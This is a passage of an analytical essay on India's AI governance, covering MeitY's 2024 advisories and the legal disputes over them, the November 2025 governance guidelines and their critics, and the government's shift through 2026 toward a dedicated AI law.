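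The law firms disagree about one detail of the synthetic content clause. On 1 March MeitY had said that labels could identify the "first originator" of a deepfake as well as the software used. JSA thought the new text kept this and added anyone who later changed the content. AZB & Partners mention only the software and the person who made the change. The difference matters for privacy because a permanent mark identifying the first creator could expose satirists as well as fraudsters.

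The second text was easier to comply with but no clearer. After MeitY dropped the permission rule, companies apparently had to decide whether their models were unreliable enough to need a warning. Every large language model makes mistakes, so a strict reading would require a warning on all of them, while a lenient one would let each company declare its own product reliable. JSA also pointed out that a consent notice should ask for consent, but MeitY wanted it only to inform.

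The ban on bias had a similar problem. AZB & Partners noted that MeitY had not defined bias or discrimination in either text, so each company would have to apply its own standard. The firm also doubted that every platform could label synthetic content. People can easily remove watermarks, and a platform that only hosts a video has no control over the program that made it. MeitY also left the ministers' exemptions out of the new text, which still addressed all "intermediaries" and "platforms", although Indian law does not define "platform".

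### The dispute over legal force

AZB & Partners concluded that the revised advisory was not binding because MeitY had not issued it under any applicable provision of the IT Act. JSA found a power in the 2021 rules to give guidance to publishers, but doubted that it covered AI. PSA Legal's *MEITY Advisory on AI Tools and Intermediaries* described the permission clause as arguably an attempt to create a licensing system that the Act did not authorise. It added that India had no testing standard, certification scheme or recognised laboratory that could show a model to be reliable.

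Their case against the permission clause is convincing, and Vaishnaw nearly conceded it when he called the advisory non-binding. Yet MeitY had written that companies "must" get permission, and it ended the advisory with a warning about prosecution. The warning applied only to breaches of the Act and the rules, but a cautious company could easily have thought it covered the whole advisory.

In October 2022 MeitY amended the rules to require platforms to make "reasonable efforts" to stop users from sharing prohibited content. Kakkar and colleagues argued that a platform would not lose safe harbour whenever a user uploaded something unlawful, because Parliament had granted the immunity in an Act and MeitY could not cancel it with a rule. In March 2024 MeitY issued an advisory asking platforms to "ensure" that people did not use AI to share unlawful content, with no mention of reasonable efforts.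 The same argument applies to the advisory, which has less legal force than a rule and so cannot impose absolute liability either.

In April 2023, MeitY added a prohibited category to the rules, covering information about the central government's business that an official fact-checking unit had identified as false. S&R's *Investing in AI in India* records that the Bombay High Court struck this provision down in September 2024. MeitY added specific duties on AI-generated content to the binding rules in February 2026, according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026).

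### Start-ups' complaints and the case for flexibility

*Beyond the AI Advisory*, by the responsible AI research centre CeRAI, attributes the replacement to "scathing criticism from startups and investors". A permission system with no criteria and no deadline would have been hardest on small companies, which are least able to withstand product delays. Chandrasekhar's exemption gave them limited reassurance because, as AZB & Partners observed, the law defined neither "start-up" nor "large platform", and some start-ups have many users.

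The advisory also came as a surprise. BTG Advaya's *India's IT Ministry Issues Advisory on AI Products* (2024) noted that the government had repeatedly said it would not regulate AI. Sinha (2024), in *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory*, called the advisory a "rushed foray". An official suggested to Mohanty and Sahu that the idea had come from an agency other than MeitY. That would help explain the abrupt change, but the official was anonymous and had a reason to protect MeitY's reputation.

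Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, saw the episode more favourably, as evidence of the government's "nimbleness and agility". This view has some merit, since an Act with the same mistake might have taken years to amend, while MeitY removed the worst clause in two weeks. But start-ups could have pointed out the error beforehand if MeitY had published a draft, as NITI Aayog did in 2020. CeRAI's reading seems better. It agreed that guardrails were urgent before the coming national elections, but thought the reversal showed the need for more consultation and a longer-term approach.

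### The advisories and Kakkar's 2020 advice

The following comparison is between the March advisories and the advice that Kakkar and Singh gave the Department of Telecommunications in 2020. Kakkar did not make this comparison herself.

Like MeitY, Kakkar and Singh had wanted checks before release, protection against bias, and ways for people to know when they were dealing with AI. They had also accepted some advance control by the state, and suggested registration before sale in particularly sensitive sectors.

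The main difference is that Kakkar and Singh tied the strictness of a rule to the possible harm, while MeitY's permission clause depended on how well a company had tested its model, whatever the model was for. An experimental program for writing birthday poems would have needed permission. A thoroughly tested program for ranking job applicants might not have, even though it could do far more damage.

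MeitY also set goals without providing the means to reach them. Kakkar and Singh had proposed a checklist for finding bias, but MeitY only told companies not to permit any. A pop-up warning that answers may be wrong also gives users far less information than the test results in a model card.

People harmed by a biased system gained little from either text. The December advisory had at least dealt with complaints about deepfakes and other prohibited content, but it would not have covered a complaint from someone whom an algorithm had unfairly refused a loan. That person could have gone to the ombudsperson that Kakkar and Singh proposed. Kakkar and Singh had also wanted the government's own systems to face the closest scrutiny, but MeitY addressed both March advisories to intermediaries and platforms, so a police force using facial recognition would not have needed permission under them.

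## Voluntary guidelines and the move towards a law, 2025 to December 2026

While MeitY was issuing and rewriting its advisories, a subcommittee was working on a longer-term plan for AI. Mondaq's *AI Governance Guidelines* dates the subcommittee's creation to 9 November 2023 and its report to 6 January 2025. The subcommittee, which worked under an advisory group headed by the government's principal scientific adviser, wanted ministries and regulators to coordinate their AI policies. According to Storyboard18's *MeitY releases AI governance guidelines report*, it proposed a permanent Inter-Ministerial AI Coordination Committee. It also recommended a secretariat for technical advice and saw no need for a law devoted to AI.

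Rahul Matthan, a partner at the law firm Trilegal, supported all of this in *The Report on AI Regulation*, a column for the newspaper Mint, but he thought the reasoning relied too heavily on principles from richer countries. Mondaq reports that the subcommittee drew largely on the 2019 AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Matthan argued that AI only makes such countries more efficient, so they can give up some of its benefits when the risk looks too high. He argued that India needs AI to reach people whom public services have missed, so it should accept more risk. He warned that Indian AI companies would find it very hard to innovate if officials enforced the rules in the Western spirit.

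Matthan is right that people lose out by going without AI, and they lose more where doctors and teachers are scarce. But AI's mistakes would often do the most harm to the people who could gain most from it. His argument works well for a crop-advice service, because a farmer can ignore bad advice, but it is weak for software that decides who gets subsidised grain.

He also objected to one of the subcommittee's "techno-legal" measures, which build legal requirements into software. To help officials work out who was to blame for a harm, the subcommittee had suggested giving everyone in the AI industry a permanent digital identity and tracking what they did through MeitY's "consent artefact", a digital record of permission to share data. Matthan, who generally favours techno-legal methods, replied that the services handling these records cannot establish such identities or see the data that passes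 through them. He also thought the plan would use a privacy tool for the opposite of its purpose.

MeitY first gave the public until 27 January to comment, but IndiaAI records that the consultation closed a month later, with more than 2,500 submissions received. In July 2025 MeitY appointed a drafting committee to review them. Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at IIT Madras who had sat on the subcommittee, chaired the committee, and Matthan was a member. News On AIR's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) dates the release of the committee's guidelines to 5 November.

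### The seven principles

In *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), Ravindran's committee set out seven principles, or "sutras":

1. **Trust is the foundation.** People will not take up AI widely unless they trust the technology and the organisations behind it.
2. **People first.** People should have final control over AI systems as far as possible.
3. **Innovation over restraint.** Responsible innovation should come before caution, "all other things being equal".
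4. **Fairness and equity.** Developers should design and test systems so that they do not discriminate, including against marginalised communities.
5. **Accountability.** Responsibility should depend on what a company does, the risk of harm and the care the company was supposed to take.
6. **Understandable by design.** Users and regulators should get clear explanations of a system, as far as is technically feasible.
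7. **Safety, resilience and sustainability.** Systems should detect anomalies and give early warning of harm. Developers should also use resources sparingly, for instance by choosing smaller models.

NITI Aayog had also settled on seven principles in 2021, but it derived them from the Constitution. Ravindran's committee adapted its list from an August 2025 report on AI in finance by a Reserve Bank of India committee. The new list adds innovation and drops privacy, although Ravindran's committee discussed privacy under data protection law. The phrase "all other things being equal" limits the innovation principle to little more than close cases, because a regulator who has to choose between speed and safety seldom finds other things equal.

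The new list addressed much of Matthan's objection. Matthan, who had also sat on the Reserve Bank's committee, wrote in Mint that he was glad to see the principles' "pro-innovation tilt" become a hallmark of Indian AI governance. The drafting committee also favoured letting developers mine copyrighted text and data, with protection for copyright holders, which was close to a change he had asked for in January. It discussed using the data-sharing system behind the consent artefact to protect personal data in AI training, but warned that the system could do little about what a model did after training.

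### New bodies without new powers

The committee proposed an AI Governance Group to coordinate policy across the government. A Technology and Policy Expert Committee would advise it, and the recently established AI Safety Institute would test systems, study risks and draft standards. Enforcement would stay with sectoral regulators such as the Reserve Bank.

The committee wanted the Governance Group to be "small and effective", but it suggested at least fourteen ministries, regulators and advisory bodies as members, with the principal scientific adviser as chair. None of them represents the public or civil society. The expert committee would bring in engineers, lawyers, administrators and national security specialists. NITI Aayog's proposed Council for Ethics and Technology was to include social scientists and civil society, so the proposed membership had narrowed since 2021. The committee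 called its list illustrative, and MeitY could still widen it.

### Voluntary commitments and existing laws

The committee relied mainly on voluntary measures for companies, such as codes of practice, technical standards and self-certification. Companies would publish reports on the risks of their systems, or send reports containing trade secrets confidentially to regulators. Competitors and civil society would watch for violations. Companies that adopted safeguards might get access to regulatory sandboxes, technical help or a government certificate. The committee advised regulators to avoid compulsory approvals and licences unless they were necessary, the reverse of MeitY's permission rule of March 2024.

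Some measures might become compulsory as the industry matured, but the committee was inconsistent about which ones. In its discussion of complaints, it said organisations "should" give people an accessible way to report harm, but its recommendations a page later would "mandate" such a system. It also wanted to require human oversight in sensitive sectors. It did not specify a legal power for either requirement.

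The committee also proposed a national database of AI incidents to collect evidence of harm in India. Companies could report their own failures confidentially and without fear of penalties. This partly resembles the aviation-style investigations that Kakkar and Singh suggested in 2020, but a voluntary database depends on companies to submit facts that an investigator could look for directly. A company that wrongly cuts people off from a service may not know it has done so.

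The committee concluded that a separate AI law was "not needed given the current assessment of risks". It argued that existing laws dealt with many of the dangers. Someone who uses a deepfake to impersonate another person, for example, may break both the IT Act and the criminal code. The committee relied on the Digital Personal Data Protection Act to cover the use of personal data in training. Parliament had passed that Act in August 2023, but it was still not in force when the committee wrote.

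Recruitment software is a good test of this argument. The committee listed four laws that might apply if such software discriminates, covering disability, transgender people, wages, and atrocities against Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes. The list was only illustrative, but none of the four laws deals with religion, and the constitutional ban on religious discrimination applies mainly to the state. A rejected applicant would also have to find out that software had made the decision, and why.

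The committee accepted that there were gaps and asked for an urgent review of the law, including the ban on prenatal sex tests, because an AI model that reads scans could reveal the sex of a foetus. It also wanted Parliament to amend the IT Act to say who is responsible for what an AI system produces. It thought safe harbour would probably not protect many systems that generate or alter content, and it cited a CCG report by Vasudev Devadasan, one of Kakkar's co-authors on safe harbour, when discussing this problem. Its timetable put amendments to existing laws in the medium term and new laws in the long term.

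### Sinha's criticism

Amber Sinha (2025), in *India’s New AI Governance Plan is Much Ado About Nothing*, thought the government had hardly regulated at all, whereas Matthan had worried that it would regulate too much. Sinha saw the guidelines as industry self-regulation and found them "conspicuously light" on accountability and liability. The committee had blamed weak enforcement of existing laws but offered little to improve it. The government specifically addressed only deepfakes, a politically sensitive subject, and largely left alone uses such as facial recognition in public services. Sinha suspected that it mainly wanted a framework to show at the international AI summit in New Delhi the following February.

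The committee proposed a liability system in which responsibility would rise with the risk, and it identified specific laws that needed amending, so "much ado about nothing" is too harsh. But Sinha was right about enforcement. Even the government's summary, PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), concedes that voluntary frameworks "lack legal enforceability" and that it is unclear how to divide liability among developers, deployers and users. The guidelines were not binding. Matthan (2025) pointed out in *India's guidelines on AI governance will aid innovation* that they were a committee's recommendations, and that the government still had to decide what to do with them.

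MeitY's binding rules of February 2026 dealt with deepfakes. According to The Pioneer, social media platforms now have three hours to take down AI-generated content that a court or a competent authority has flagged. The rules define such content as audio or visual material that appears real, and exempt routine editing and good-faith educational work. MeitY also proposed labels that would stay visible as long as the content is on screen.

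### Kakkar's article of February 2026

Kakkar does not appear to have commented publicly on the November guidelines. Her clearest recent statement on AI governance is *Unique opportunity for India to cement new global model of AI governance*, an article she wrote with a CCG colleague for the Hindustan Times. It appeared on 18 February 2026, the day before political leaders were due at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. The newspaper gives only the writers' first names, Jhalak and Shashank. Shashank, CCG's associate director, is probably Shashank Mohan, who had written with Kakkar about safe harbour.

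The two authors wanted India to use the summit to speak for the "Global South", the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America, without pretending that they all have the same needs. They organised their advice under the government's three themes for the summit: people, planet and progress.

On progress, they argued that companies develop many popular AI systems in rich countries and release them elsewhere without training or testing them for the people there, and they expected this to cause significant harm. The article gives no example of such a failure, but the argument continues one that Kakkar and Singh made in 2020 about checking imported systems. Ravindran's committee had accepted part of this argument and recommended datasets for testing whether AI systems are fair in Indian conditions. Under the guidelines, though, a foreign company could mostly decide whether to run the tests.

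Kakkar and her colleague named three harms for which people need redress: welfare decisions that nobody can explain, deepfakes used to harass women, and misinformation that damages democracy. They called for a "strong agenda for transparency and accountability" but left out the practical tools in the 2020 submission, such as model cards and an ombudsperson. A short newspaper article has little room for these tools, but a reader could not tell from it whom a family should approach after losing its benefits.

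They were more specific about who should take part in governance. They wanted India to push for the recognition of grassroots organisations, civil society and scholars of law, policy and the social sciences, as well as technical experts. They wrote that the summit's outcomes should set out specific ways for vulnerable communities to influence the design of AI systems. This is their biggest difference from the November guidelines, which gave civil society a part in reporting violations but no seat on the proposed Governance Group. Affected people often know about problems that experts miss. For example, an official in Delhi may not realise that day labourers in one district share a phone among several families, so they would miss a message asking them to confirm their eligibility for grain.

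Under the theme of people, Kakkar and her colleague discussed the gig workers who label training data and moderate content. The work is mentally taxing and comes without the benefits of formal employment. Kakkar and her colleague wanted India to offer to build frameworks that would give these workers dignity, fair pay, and a share of the industry's skills and knowledge. They did not say what fair pay would be or who would enforce it. A summit declaration could set a common aim, but workers would need labour law or enforceable contracts to claim fair pay. India would also have to win the support of other countries that supply this labour, or companies could move the work to wherever it was cheapest.

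They also worried that AI systems trained without local languages and histories would erase indigenous knowledge. They proposed creating and maintaining open, multilingual datasets, building on two government projects: Bhashini, a language platform, and AIKosh, a collection of datasets. Under "planet", they asked for data centres that run on renewable energy and cool their machines without taking water from local communities. They also wanted fair access to rare earth materials without having to side with a dominant bloc of countries.

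This last point helps explain the "third way" they urged on India. They did not describe the first two ways, but they connected the third with "strategic autonomy", meaning India's freedom to act independently of the great powers. The third way is mainly a diplomatic position. It would not settle whether India's own rules should be binding, and the article does not call for an AI statute.

Kakkar and Matthan both distrust approaches to AI imported from abroad, but they draw nearly opposite conclusions. Matthan thinks foreign caution may keep AI from people who need it. Kakkar and her colleague think foreign systems that haven't been tested locally may harm those people. The views are partly compatible, since a government could spread AI quickly and still require local tests before using it for welfare. Kakkar and Matthan disagree over what to do when tests are slow or expensive. For decisions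 about food or medical care, Kakkar's caution seems the better rule, because the person who loses out may have no other source of help.

### CCG's work around the summit

CCG and the Global Network Initiative, which brings together technology companies, civil society and academics, held two days of events in the week of the summit. *Mapping Faultlines* (Jabeen, Choudaha and colleagues, 2026), written by four CCG staff members, describes the discussions. It does not name the speakers or mention Kakkar, so none of the views it reports can be attributed to her.

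One speaker warned that people can take part in a consultation without any change in who holds power. Others said that governments often copy foreign laws that do not suit their countries, and that principles such as fairness mean little until someone turns them into technical requirements engineers can follow. The Centre for Communication Governance's *Operationalising AI Safety* addresses the problem of putting principles into practice by matching the risks at each stage of an AI system's life with ways to govern them.

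Industry representatives complained about the cost of compliance. Jabeen and colleagues estimate this cost at 30 to 40 per cent for digital sectors in some jurisdictions, but do not say what it is a percentage of, so the figure is of little use as evidence. The general point is still reasonable, because a large company can afford lawyers more easily than a new one.

The Centre for Communication Governance (CCG) and its partner later sent the United Nations advice titled *Written Inputs to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. According to its summary, the document calls for governance grounded in human rights, with stronger oversight of governments as well as industry. It also covers labour rights and the environment, two subjects in Kakkar's article, but CCG published it on behalf of a coalition and the summary does not name her.

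### The government changes its mind about a law

On 19 December 2025 the government told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament, that India did not need a single AI law for all sectors at that stage. Its position had begun to shift by June 2026, when Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister in charge of MeitY, told the news agency PTI that the existing information technology law was written well before the rapid rise of AI and that a new legal framework might be necessary.

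S. Krishnan, the most senior civil servant at MeitY, went further on 3 July. He said existing laws had been adequate for early concerns such as deepfakes, but "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation", The Pioneer reported. Krishnan had written a foreword to the November guidelines. According to Sinha, he said at their release that the government had deliberately chosen not to lead with regulation. He now said his ministry could prepare a draft law, but he would not predict when it would come out. Kumar (2026), in *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*, linked the change to cyber threats as well as deepfakes.

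Krishnan gave another reason later that month. The United States had been the loudest opponent of AI regulation, he said, but was now regulating access to certain frontier models, the most advanced AI systems. IANS's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026) quotes him as wanting "a well-calibrated set of rules" with guardrails that AI platforms must follow. The American example shows that regulation had become more respectable, but not what India should regulate, since rules on access to frontier models would do nothing about a badly designed welfare system.

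On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month. Business Today's *‘Time has come’* (2026) reported his view that the government must regulate AI, and the Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026) described the paper as the foundation for a "techno-legal" framework. According to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026), Vaishnaw said safety was the most important subject. He was particularly worried about deepfakes, and also wanted the paper to cover training in new skills and ways to ensure nobody was left behind. He thought legislation alone could not govern AI, and that industry should take the main responsibility for managing the risks.

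These remarks left the form of regulation open. A techno-legal framework could mean an Act that requires companies to label AI-generated videos, or it could mean technical standards that they adopt voluntarily. Vaishnaw was clearer on 23 October, when he said that AI's risks now justified a law and additional regulation. By then he was promising the paper in the "coming weeks", without a date. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) noted that he did not explain what had prompted the change. He named banking, manufacturing, services, finance and insurance as sectors rapidly adopting AI, but did not propose any duties for them. His list did not include policing or welfare, where Kakkar and Singh had wanted the strictest rules.

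The change is technically consistent with the November guidelines, because Ravindran's committee had ruled out a law only on its view of the risks at the time. But the committee had expected to collect evidence of harm and review existing laws before any new legislation. Officials publicly justified the change mostly by citing deepfakes, cyber threats and developments abroad. A published review of the gaps in Indian law would have made a stronger case and helped people comment on whatever the government proposed.

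The month passed without a consultation paper. On 6 December the Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that MeitY attributed the delay to advances in AI models, at a time of international concern about AI and encryption. Waiting has some merit, because a paper written mainly about deepfakes could miss more serious dangers from newer systems. But AI models will keep advancing, and the paper does not have to settle anything. MeitY could publish its questions and revise its proposals as the answers came in. It would then still have to draft a bill, which Parliament would have to pass.
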